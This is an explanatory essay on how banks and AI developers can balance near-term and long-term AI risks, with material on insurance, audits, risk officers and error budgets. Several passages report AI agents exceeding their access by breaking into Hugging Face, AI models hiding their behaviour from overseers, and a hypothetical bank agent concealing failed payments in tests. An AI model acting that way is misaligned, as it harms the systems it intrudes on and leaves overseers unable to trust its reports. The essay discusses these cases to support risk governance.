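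Anthropic, by contrast, went ahead with its sale and announced the training delay 11 days after its shares began trading. The sale raised $81 billion, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. A company with that much new money can more easily wait six weeks than one that still has to persuade investors. The timing fits an explanation based on incentives, but the company may also have needed two months after the September essay to decide what to do.

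Anthropic plans to keep publishing how it divides its computing power. If safety still gets about 6% of research computing in the next figures, the staff transfers will have changed less than they appear to. A much higher share would be harder to dismiss as publicity, provided that Anthropic counts safety work the same way and the independent evaluators it has invited can check the figure.

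## When is it reasonable to concentrate on near-term AI risks?

A frontier developer that delays a model because of what later models might do is responding to a danger it is helping to create. Most organisations are not helping to create that danger. A hospital with two AI specialists, for example, may already have unreliable or biased systems to fix, and it could be right to put both people on that work.

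### Accountability for systems already in use

The campaign group AlgorithmWatch argues that society as a whole should set a similar priority. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say they take long-term risks seriously, but they object to how much attention goes to superintelligence (AI that exceeds people at most mental tasks) when existing models already need urgent governance.

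Loi and colleagues particularly dislike calculations that multiply even a 1% chance of human extinction by everyone who might ever live. The result outweighs any harm to people alive today, including violations of their rights, yet the 1% is a personal judgement about something that has never happened. They also suspect that such calculations favour dangers with short, simple causes. Violations of human rights could weaken democracies until they can no longer cooperate against a global threat, but this path to disaster gets far less attention than AI escaping control.

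This objection is weaker against planning inside a company. The case for the hypothetical $20 million safeguard did not count future generations. But its probabilities were made up, so the complaint about false precision still applies.

Loi and colleagues add that a focus on distant risks suits AI companies because it does not threaten their current profits. This was easier to argue in 2025, before OpenAI held back a model and Anthropic postponed training one.

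Some evidence suggests that talk of extinction does not distract people from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested how different accounts of AI risk affect people's concerns. They ran three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, according to DIZH, a research programme of Zurich's universities. Participants remained highly concerned about current problems even after reading dramatic warnings. But it is harder for a team to work on two problems than for a person to worry about both, because the team's time is limited. If the bank's four testers spend 500 hours on the agents of 2030, they have 500 fewer hours for this year's agents.

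### Resilience instead of prediction

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the world about as much as electricity did, but over decades. They argue that organisations give a system important tasks only after it has proved reliable at less important ones, so a system that took commands too literally would fail long before anyone gave it real power.

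They call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system pursues harmful goals of its own, a "speculative" risk because the true risk might be zero. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before further measurements settled the question. But they say nobody has similar past events or a precise model from which to calculate a probability for AI, and experts' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude.

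Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, which means acting before harm occurs to limit the damage when it does. They favour "no regret" measures that help however AI develops, such as early warning systems, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. Their advice is for governments, but a bank could apply it by practising how to run without its AI agents. This practice would help whether the agents stopped because of a power cut, a supplier's bankruptcy or a loss of control.

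*AI is not normal technology*, a critical reply from May 2026, argues that gradual early effects do not make AI a normal technology, but accepts that the policy conclusions may be correct.

Detailed plans can also go out of date. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) cites a 1992 American law on home taping, which personal computers soon made mostly obsolete. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, interviewer Yascha Mounk recalls a technologist who predicted in 2017 that robots would be building skyscrapers within 18 months. A company that had planned around that forecast would have wasted money.

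Forecasts can also be too cautious. The International Energy Agency repeatedly predicted that growth in solar power would level off, but the industry kept growing by roughly 25% a year. Winter and Bullock conclude that governments should avoid detailed rules for now but start building expertise and secure ways to test AI, since both take years. A company could similarly train people before it knows exactly which controls they will need.

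### What the 2026 incidents changed

Kapoor and Narayanan revised part of their view after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they admit that they were "too confident" that companies would take basic precautions, underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking, and paid too little attention to dangers that arise while a developer is still testing a model.

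They still think the incidents support much of their argument. Known control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, and the agents' misbehaviour became public while they were far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done. If later systems also give early warnings, organisations will have time to respond.

This supports the idea that work on present risks also protects against later ones. The IBM developers' limits on their agents' tools might do this. The Indian Express opinion article *The AI race has a bigger risk than extinction* similarly argues that people can doubt predictions of extinction and still ask whether anyone can withdraw a system's access or stop it.

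*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) is less reassuring. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts set up by the UN General Assembly, found that all three conditions researchers had named for loss of control had come together outside a laboratory. It leaves open whether today's safeguards will work once agents can understand them and plan around them. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it refuses to treat the uncertainty as a sign that AI will stay controllable.

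The two readings have more in common than they seem to. Basic security would have stopped these agents, but nobody has shown that it would stop much more capable ones. On either reading, a bank that lacks basic security should put it in place next. The readings differ on what the bank should do afterwards.

### What deployers can leave to others

About 88% of the companies in a 2024 survey thought that developers should reduce the risks of generative AI. They are right about some of this work, because a bank cannot study how a rented model reasons, and thousands of deployers would waste money repeating the same research. Kapoor and Narayanan want the law to make AI companies liable for what their agents do, which would give developers more reason to do the work.

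But a developer does not know every system that a customer will connect to its model. In *Is AI slipping beyond human control?*, Tondapu warns that organisations may hand over control gradually, through ordinary decisions about access. A system that flags a suspicious payment only gives staff information, but it gains authority if it can also freeze the account. The bank's product manager decides whether to grant that authority, and the developer may never hear about it.

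Some dangers also arise only when AI systems interact. The Australian AI Safety Institute warns deployers that risks increase when agents from different organisations interact (Nair, *The volatility of agentic chatter*). Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said in November that loss-of-control events "could easily occur in financial markets", according to the Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'*. A developer could test its own model thoroughly and still miss a failure that starts between two banks' agents.

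Governments can fill some of these gaps, but slowly. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* finds important limits in the EU's requirement to report serious incidents. If developers don't have to report a failure, the bank may not learn that the model it uses has failed elsewhere. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan call the American government's record on resilience underwhelming. They say resilience requires many organisations to invest, including schools, hospitals and power companies, and that attackers can use a new AI capability before businesses adopt it.

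Sætra and Danaher write that making a risk "someone else's problem" is attractive for the company that transfers it, but not for society.

### Preparations that take years

Banks already face a risk from quantum computing, and preparing for it late could be expensive. Encryption protects their payments and records, and a powerful enough quantum computer could break much of the encryption now in use. Past changes of encryption took 10 to 15 years, according to a US government cryptographer quoted in The Korea Times' *Why the race is on to protect encryption from AI and quantum* (2026).

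The expected date has moved earlier. In October 2025, Playtech's Romanian article *Companiile din domeniul financiar trebuie să se pregătească acum pentru computerele cuantice* said that such a computer might be 10 to 20 years away. By December 2026, The Korea Times reported that some experts saw a significant chance of one between 2029 and 2031. The two estimates may come from different experts, but a bank that had planned for 2040 would now have to hurry. AI has added to the urgency. The US National Security Agency called discoveries by AI companies a significant threat to encryption, although other American agencies saw no immediate or widespread danger.

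Mosca's theorem can be used to work out when a bank needs to start replacing its encryption. If the years its data must stay secret plus the years the replacement takes exceed the years until a quantum computer arrives, some secrets will be exposed. Suppose a bank's records must stay secret for seven years, the replacement takes five, and the computer arrives in 2034. Any record sent from 2027 onwards needs the new encryption, so the bank should have started in 2022.

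A bank can refund wrong payments, so it can tolerate a few and learn from them. But if attackers copy its encrypted records now, it cannot get the copies back, and the attackers can read them later.

The consultancy BCG also estimates that a rushed change could cost the world's banks up to $25 billion, compared with about $12 billion for a smoother one, according to BNT's Bulgarian news report *ЕЦБ призовава банките да ускорят мерките за киберсигурност*. BCG sells advice to banks, so it could benefit from their alarm. Only 8% of the 85 banks in a European Banking Authority survey had a roadmap for the change.

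The same case supports the warning about detailed plans. On 30 November, Anthropic said its AI had found an algorithm that lowered the company's long-term confidence in two of the new encryption standards. A bank that installs them may eventually have to replace them too. It would still benefit from a list of everywhere it uses encryption, and from systems that let it swap encryption methods. PYMNTS's *Frontier AI Finds Cracks in the Math Behind Bank Security* lists payments, cash machines, mobile apps and old core systems among the places a bank would have to search.

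### What a two-year wait costs

In an invented example, the bank wants a programme to contain a failure in which several banks' agents move money at once. The programme takes three years to build, and the failure has a 5% chance of happening each year. The chance that it happens before the programme is ready is 1 − 0.95³, or 14%. If the bank waits two years before it starts, the chance rises to 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%.

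The bank could also do the first year's work during the two-year wait, and would then be ready after four years.

| Chance of the failure each year | Start now | Do the first year's work while waiting | Wait two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 19% | 23% |
| 20% | 49% | 59% | 67% |

Waiting adds about 8 percentage points to the risk at 5% a year and 18 points at 20% a year. Whether that is too much depends on what the bank gains by waiting.

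Suppose the programme costs $20 million and would prevent a $100 million loss. There is a 40% chance that the bank will discover in two years that it needs a different design and must start again, so starting now wastes $8 million on average. In the other 60% of cases, an early start protects the bank during the fourth and fifth years. On average, that protection is worth about $5 million if the annual chance of the loss is 5%, and $11 million if it is 20%. The bank should therefore wait if the chance is 5% and start now if it is 20%.

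The two options are about equal if the annual chance is 9%. Two people who agree about the programme's cost, its benefits and the risk of a bad design can therefore reach opposite conclusions if one puts the chance at 5% and the other at 20%. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly object that nobody knows the annual chance. The bank only needs to judge whether it is above or below 9%, but even that judgement may be little more than a guess.

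Advance warning matters as much as the probability. If the bank could count on three years' notice, it could wait for the warning and still prepare in time. People who expect AI to misbehave visibly before it becomes dangerous can reasonably wait longer than those who expect it to hide its behaviour. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the panel warns that by the time evidence is clear, it may be too late to act.

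The size of the loss matters too. *'Warning shots' for AI*, from the careers advice group 80,000 Hours, says that losing control of powerful AI could cause a global catastrophe within one to ten years, and perhaps leave humanity permanently without power over its future. Nobody could learn from that mistake and do better next time. This gives a frontier developer, which could help cause such a loss, a reason to start early even if the annual chance is well below 9%.

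### Which of the bank's tasks can wait

Sætra and Danaher would handle both near-term and long-term AI risks through ordinary risk management. They warn against overlooking real dangers or inventing imaginary ones. Precautions against an exaggerated risk can do more harm than the risk itself. Under the principle of proportionality, effort should match the size of each risk. A company might therefore assign most of its staff to biased decisions that are happening now and a few to an unlikely disaster.

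Proponents of this approach accept that some critics will reject it, because choosing which risks to count is itself a political decision. This is a serious difficulty in a public debate but a smaller one for a bank, whose board has the authority to choose.

The bank could sort its tasks by how long they take, whether it could repair the harm, and how quickly the work would go out of date:

| Task | When to start | Reason |
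|---|---|---|
| Keep enough staff who can run payments by hand | Now | Once experienced people leave, the bank may need years to replace them |
| Record every action the agents take | Now | The bank cannot recreate missing records after a failure |
| Negotiate notice of model changes | Before signing the next contract | The bank loses bargaining power as it comes to depend on the supplier |
| Decide whether agents may add payees or freeze accounts | Before granting each permission | Customers may suffer before anyone can reverse the action |
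| Agree with other banks how to stop a shared failure | Now, with a small team | The bank cannot do it alone, and agreement takes time |
| Buy a tool to detect deception by the models of 2030 | Later | Today's tool would probably be out of date |
| Hire nearly 670 people to check payments | Later, if volumes rise | The bank may find a better control first |
| Study how to train honest models | Leave to developers | The bank cannot retrain the model |

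Few of the tasks that should start now are expensive. The bank could also rehearse a failure in an afternoon. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* describes exercises in April and June 2025 built around a loss of control at a frontier developer. More than a year before the attack on Hugging Face, these exercises showed that monitoring and response lagged well behind the models' capabilities.

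### When a near-term focus becomes neglect

The bank makes a real choice if its directors know which tasks they are postponing and why, and have decided what would make them reconsider. They might set a date for a review, or agree to hold one when an agent can work for a week without supervision or a rival's agents cause a serious loss. They also need someone to watch for those events, or the review won't happen.

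Concentrating on near-term risks is neglect if nobody has considered the later ones, or if the bank postpones a three-year task while counting on six months' warning. Infosecurity Magazine's opinion article *Crypto-Procrastination* describes security chiefs so busy with threats such as ransomware that changing their encryption seems too distant to start. Their priorities may be sensible each day, but the change still starts too late.

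A small deployer can reasonably postpone more work on longer-term risks than a frontier developer can. A regional bank that uses an agent only to draft letters can switch it off and write the letters itself. A frontier developer sells the same model to thousands of customers and is often the only company that can change how the model behaves. If the bank plans to leave a risk to its developer, it should get the developer's agreement in writing, because the developer may be assuming that customers will handle that risk.

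## What has made organisations look further ahead?

A board can schedule a review of the risks it has postponed, but at that review it will still be under pressure for quick results, and it may still lack specialists or hear too little from them. Researchers have tested some remedies for these problems and only proposed others. The tests looked at related subjects, such as research spending, bank losses and how carefully engineers look for present-day harm. None measured how well an organisation prepared for AI risks several years away.

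| Remedy | Cause it addresses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Pay executives for long-term results | Incentives | Tested at American companies, but not on AI |
| Make developers insure against catastrophes | Incentives | Proposed, with a precedent in nuclear power |
| Require risk management and protect whistleblowers | Incentives and communication | Recent laws, plus interviews about older ones |
| Give staff training, coaching and templates | Skills | Little effect at one organisation |
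| Appoint a strong, independent risk manager | Communication and authority | Compared across American banks |
| Show staff concrete stories of harm | Communication | Tested on 29 people |
| Let developers help decide how to follow the law | Skills and communication | Tried once, with eight people |
| Bring in outside auditors | Incentives and communication | Proposed |

### Pay that depends on later results

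Companies that plan far ahead may do well partly because profitable companies can more easily afford long projects. To separate cause from effect, Flammer and Bansal (2017), in *Does a Long-Term Orientation Create Value?*, studied shareholder votes on proposals to pay executives for long-term results, for example with shares that executives cannot sell immediately. A company where such a proposal wins 50.1% of the vote should be much like one where it wins 49.9%. Chance largely decides which of them adopts the new pay, so any later difference between the two groups probably results from the pay.

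On the day of the vote, share prices rose 1.14% more at companies where the proposal narrowly passed than at those where it narrowly failed. For a company worth $10 billion, that is a difference of $114 million. Profitability fell slightly the following year and then rose, as we would expect if managers had started projects that took time to pay off.

The companies also spent more on research and produced more patents. More of these patents were either great successes or failures, and more explored fields new to the company. Ratings of how the companies treated their employees and the environment improved too. March had argued that organisations drift towards refining what they already do, and the move into new fields suggests that pay can counter this drift.

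However, more research would not necessarily make AI safer. A developer that paid its executives for long-term results might spend the extra research money on training larger models. Such pay also would not make executives take into account damage that the company could never pay for.

The results apply to companies that attract activist shareholders, including nearly all large public companies in the United States. They may not hold for a private start-up, where a few investors can already set executives' pay.

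### Compulsory insurance against catastrophe

Insurance could address some of the losses that executive pay leaves out, because a premium turns part of a possible future loss into a cost this year. Trout proposes that governments require each of the few frontier developers to carry at least about $2 billion of insurance against specific catastrophes. The policy could not exclude failures of critical infrastructure, harm from chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or failures that arise when many AI agents interact.

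A developer could not meet the requirement through a subsidiary that insures only its parent, because such an insurer would do little to restrain its owner. Trout expects the largest companies to use such subsidiaries if the law allows it.

Ordinary insurers would probably not sell the cover. After talking to some of them, Trout thinks a few might insure a few hundred million dollars, for a premium of 6% to 10% of the maximum payout, but that the market would probably fail much above $500 million. Governments would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, and threaten to force insurers into a joint pool if the developers did not. At a premium of 10%, $2 billion of cover would cost $200 million, which the leading developers could afford.

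One precedent is American Nuclear Insurers, which employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants and bases each plant's premium partly on what its inspectors find. Most of the best-known cases of insurers making an industry safer involved mutual insurers, whose customers share the savings when accidents become rarer.

The invented $20 million safeguard shows why a mutual might help. If an insurer had promised to pay $2 billion and knew that the safeguard cut the risk in year 8 from 2% to 1%, it could reduce that year's premium by $20 million (1% of $2 billion). The company would value that saving at $8.1 million today. This would raise the safeguard's total value to the company from $4.0 million to $12.1 million, which is still less than its price.

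Suppose the $20 million pays for research that protects five rival companies, all members of one mutual. The research would save the mutual an expected $100 million in payouts in year 8, a saving worth about $40 million today even at a 12% discount rate. The mutual could therefore profit from funding research that no member would pay for alone.

This assumes that the insurer can tell a 2% risk from a 1% risk. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that it could. According to Trout, their 2025 paper on the lessons of cyber insurance describes how hard it will be to price a particular AI company's risk. If they are right, a careful developer could pay the same premium as a careless one, with no discount for the safeguard.

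Trout replies that a government agency would know no more than an insurer, since most of the experts work for the developers. An insurer could also refuse to cover a company that lacked basic precautions, as cyber insurers do when a customer doesn't use two-factor authentication. Even a crude premium based on the size of the business would discourage a developer from expanding too fast.

In 2017, the NotPetya cyberattack cost insurers about $3 billion, yet American cyber insurers paid out only 32% of the premiums they collected that year. This suggests that insurers can charge enough overall for a poorly understood risk. It is weak evidence that they can tell riskier customers from safer ones, which Schwarcz and Wolff doubt.

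Insurers have done much worse with dangers they had not considered, such as long pandemic lockdowns. Trout suggests that the law could make AI insurers search systematically for new threats. Without such a duty, an insurer that renewed its policies every year would have little reason to study the models of 2031. Insurance is also better suited to disasters from which society can recover, because no payout could make up for a permanent loss of control over AI.

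### What persuades companies to spend

Deng and colleagues reviewed studies and found four approaches that people who do responsible AI work have used to win support from leaders: making the work easier, appealing to long-term profit and reputation, showing that customers want it, and pointing to the law.

Tools that fit into a team's normal routine can make responsible AI work easier, although researchers have often tested their tools outside real workplaces. Many practitioners also tell their leaders that responsible AI will protect the brand and avoid lawsuits. This argument can backfire, and several studies describe companies that adopted fairness or transparency tools mainly for publicity, or acted on ethics only when it was also profitable.

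Customer demand offers a quicker reward. In two of the studies, work on explaining AI decisions gained support once colleagues saw that customers wanted it. Customers mostly ask about problems they can already see, but a large deployer could use its buying power to ask about problems that may arise later.

Laws can influence companies before they take effect. Practitioners cited existing and expected rules to justify spending, and this worked especially well in companies that already had legal and compliance departments. A future law is easier to plan for than an unfamiliar AI failure because it usually has a date, a text and a penalty.

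Some evidence suggests that laws influence what organisations focus on. Privacy was the top concern in all four surveys that compared practitioners' concerns, and it is also the area where regulation has been strongest. European practitioners were consistently more aware of responsible AI, and often mentioned EU rules. But in finance, hiring and health care, which have laws against discrimination, companies often made fairness testing a formal requirement without giving anyone the support or expertise to do it.

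### What newer laws require of developers

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, includes a safety chapter for the most capable models. Under it, developers should assign responsibility for severe risks at every level of the company, including oversight by the board, and give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. The code also lists signs of a healthy attitude to risk, such as reminding workers every year of the whistleblower policy and not retaliating against those who report dangers to the authorities. Signing is voluntary, but developers can use the code to show that they comply with the EU AI Act.

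California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers of very large models with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and describe the internal governance they will use to carry it out. The law sets no minimum for staff or spending.

SB 53 also protects employees responsible for addressing critical safety risks if they report a serious danger. Large developers must provide an anonymous reporting channel and pass the reports to their officers and directors at least once a quarter. In principle, this lets a concern reach the board without going through four hand-offs.

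A developer can still change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This kind of law would make public, but not prevent, a change like Anthropic's in February 2026, when the company dropped its commitment to stop even if other developers did not.

For deployers, the most relevant rule may be the EU's duty on AI literacy, which took effect in February 2025. It required developers and deployers to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough for their work. Less than ten months later, the European Commission proposed replacing it with a duty on the Commission and member states to encourage such training. Because the law may soon change, a company that trains staff only because the law requires it has a reason to wait.

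These rules are too new to show whether companies will prepare better for dangers five years away. A developer could respond by publishing a framework or opening a new reporting channel without spending more to prepare for those dangers or delaying a risky release.

### Risk managers with real authority

Banks provide longer-running evidence on whether giving someone authority over risk helps. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli built an index of how strong and independent risk management was at large American banking groups. Its measures included whether the chief risk officer was a senior executive and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's.

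A study of banks found that those with more powerful risk managers before the 2008 financial crisis were less exposed to extreme losses during it, and had fewer bad loans and better returns. From 1995 to 2010, having more powerful risk managers in one year went with a lower risk of extreme losses in the next. The study cannot fully rule out that cautious banks both appointed powerful risk managers and made safer loans. But it measured actual losses, whereas most research on AI governance relies on what people say about their employers.

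Silicon Valley Bank shows how little a risk department can achieve without authority. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes how the bank's risk staff found in a test that rising interest rates would reduce the value of its bonds. They responded by changing the assumptions in the bank's risk model. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss, its customers rushed to withdraw their money, and it collapsed.

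Appointing an official critic may not help much either. In experiments, a team member told to argue against the group had limited effect when the others saw the dissent as a formality. Kroll and colleagues argue that critics need independence, access to information, influence over the decision and protection from retaliation.

### Templates that staff ignored, and stories they read

If staff do not know how to look for risks, an employer might give them training and a form to fill in. Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, watched one technology organisation try this with responsible AI (RAI). They sat in on 15 meetings and working sessions from April to November 2023, and also interviewed staff.

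The organisation's governance team had written templates with step-by-step instructions, provided training and coached people individually. Most data scientists still did as little as they could. One skipped the parts of a template about fairness and validation. One team filled in its templates afterwards, and only to show clients that it had complied. When the researchers asked about possible concerns with a project, one data scientist immediately said there were none. Lack of skill cannot fully explain this, since help was available and few people wanted it.

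Nahar and colleagues suspected that news reports about biased policing or hiring had convinced people that the harms of AI had nothing to do with them. They built an AI system that writes short stories about how the reader's own project might cause harm. In a typical story, software that schedules lift repairs learns that hardly anyone uses the accessible lift and starts delaying its maintenance. The lift breaks down and traps a disabled employee for hours.

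The researchers then tested such stories on 29 practitioners from outside the organisation. Each first looked for possible harms from their own project before getting any stories. For a second task, some got ordinary AI-written stories and the others got stories designed to be surprising, concrete and severe.

| Average per person | Group with ordinary stories | Group with surprising stories |
|---|---|---|
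| Minutes on the first task, without stories | 7.5 | 5.4 |
| Minutes on the second task, with stories | 8.3 | 16.6 |
| Harms listed in the first task | 1.46 | 1.31 |
| Harms listed in the second task | 1.31 | 2.31 |
| New categories of harm in the second task | 0.31 | 1.38 |

On the second task, the group with surprising stories spent twice as long as the other group. This comparison is safer than the group's threefold increase from the first task to the second, part of which may be chance because the group happened to be quicker at the start. People may also spend longer on a task because it confuses them, but this group found more kinds of harm as well.

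Two months later, nine participants answered a follow-up message. Six of them had read the surprising stories, and all six described changes to their work, such as stricter checks on data. The other three had not yet changed anything. Nine people are too few to show a lasting effect, and those who had changed something were probably more likely to reply.

The tasks concerned fairness, but a similar story might help a bank's engineers imagine the agents of 2030. However, the method selects stories because they are severe and surprising, so it may draw attention to a dramatic failure when an ordinary one is more likely. Loi and colleagues criticised predictions of human extinction on much the same grounds.

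### Ninety minutes at a start-up

Developers may also take more interest in a rule if they help decide how to follow it. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026), in *Engaged AI Governance*, tried this at a start-up that makes AI software for industrial training. Its products were not high-risk under the EU AI Act, but its leaders wanted to prepare in case stricter requirements applied later. Jarvers, the company's AI governance officer, had previously done most of this work alone.

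In November 2025, eight employees spent 90 minutes on 14 requirements from the Act. They wrote down what they already did, suggested what to do next, and charted each suggestion by its benefit and the effort it would take. The company turned the results into a 12-month plan and added the tasks to the system it used for its other development work.

Some requirements matched what the developers already wanted. The Act requires high-risk systems to keep logs, and the team needed a way to trace errors that customers reported, so one tool could serve both purposes. The product already met other requirements, such as telling users they were dealing with AI. One employee said afterwards that governance now seemed "less like a necessary evil".

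The conflict over resources remained. Seven of the eight agreed after the workshop that governance competed with product quality for time and money. They also placed formal risk management and technical documentation among the tasks that took a lot of effort for little benefit, because these seemed to serve auditors rather than users.

That is a serious limit for longer-term risk, which companies would normally plan for through formal risk management. The workshop made participants enthusiastic about requirements that also improved the current product. IBM's developers had set similar priorities when they ranked the risks of AI agents.

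The study followed the company for only eight weeks, and a colleague of the participants ran the workshop, so some of their feedback may have been polite. But the method is cheap enough for others to try. The start-up held the workshop during a planning meeting that had already brought its remote developers to the office.

### Auditors who report to the board

Outside auditors could give directors information that does not depend on what executives choose to pass on. Brundage and colleagues propose that independent experts use non-public information to check frontier developers' claims about safety and security. The auditors would examine the whole company, including how it makes safety decisions and uses unreleased models.

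Auditors would need access to staff, governance records and figures on computing power. They could then check, for example, Anthropic's figure for the share of its research computing that goes to safety. The board would get the full report, and outsiders could get a shorter version without confidential details.

The proposal sets out four levels of assurance. Level 1 matches the best current practice, in which auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess particular systems. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a minimum for all frontier developers, and they want the leading developers to reach level 2 soon. At level 2, auditors see more private information and look at the company more broadly. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, but at level 4 auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company.

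AI systems change often, so an audit's conclusions would expire when the facts behind them changed. A new release or a serious incident would trigger another review. Standard contract terms would make it harder for developers to shop around for a lenient auditor. Governments could give companies a reason to take part by requiring an audit of any AI system the government buys.

Nobody has yet tested whether such audits would make developers plan further ahead. Auditors would check each company against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. If none of these covered systems far more capable than today's, a developer could pass without a plan for such systems.

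### When rules produce only paperwork

Brundage and colleagues warn that auditing could become a box-ticking exercise. Kroll and colleagues argue more broadly that companies often treat documents, audits and safety tests as if these alone made a system safe. A company can satisfy a rule on paper without reducing any risk, and irrelevant documents can make a real danger harder to find. Testing for bias or security achieves little if leaders routinely release products that fail the tests.

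The objection is a reason to connect records to decisions rather than abandon them. Investigators need records to find out why a system failed, and staff need them to pass information between teams. Kroll and colleagues care about whether the organisation has agreed beforehand that a certain kind of concern will settle the matter, so that staff do not have to win the same argument every time.

Reliability engineers at large internet companies use an "error budget", which limits how much a service may fail. A service meant to be available 99.9% of the time can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once it has used up those minutes, the company can hold back new features until the service is stable again. Leaders can usually overrule this, but they have deliberately made doing so difficult, and a formal review follows if they do.

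The invented bank's directors could similarly decide now that no agent gets new permissions while tests suggest that it hides more than one failed payment in 100. The tester's result of three in 200 would then stop the launch unless a director signed an exception.

Kroll and colleagues base their argument mostly on disasters, including Challenger and Chernobyl, so it is hard to know how often organisations with the same faults avoid an accident. They also reject the debate about existential risk from hypothetical future AI, because they think it distracts people from how real systems fail. Their advice is therefore about present systems, but an agreed limit could apply just as easily to a future model.

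Error budgets work partly because a company loses customers when its own service fails. When safety conflicts with a company's long-term interests as well as its short-term ones, Kroll and colleagues expect the company to keep to a limit only under outside pressure, such as regulation. The invented bank might limit hidden payment failures on its own, but a regulator would probably have to set any limit on failures that mostly hurt other banks.
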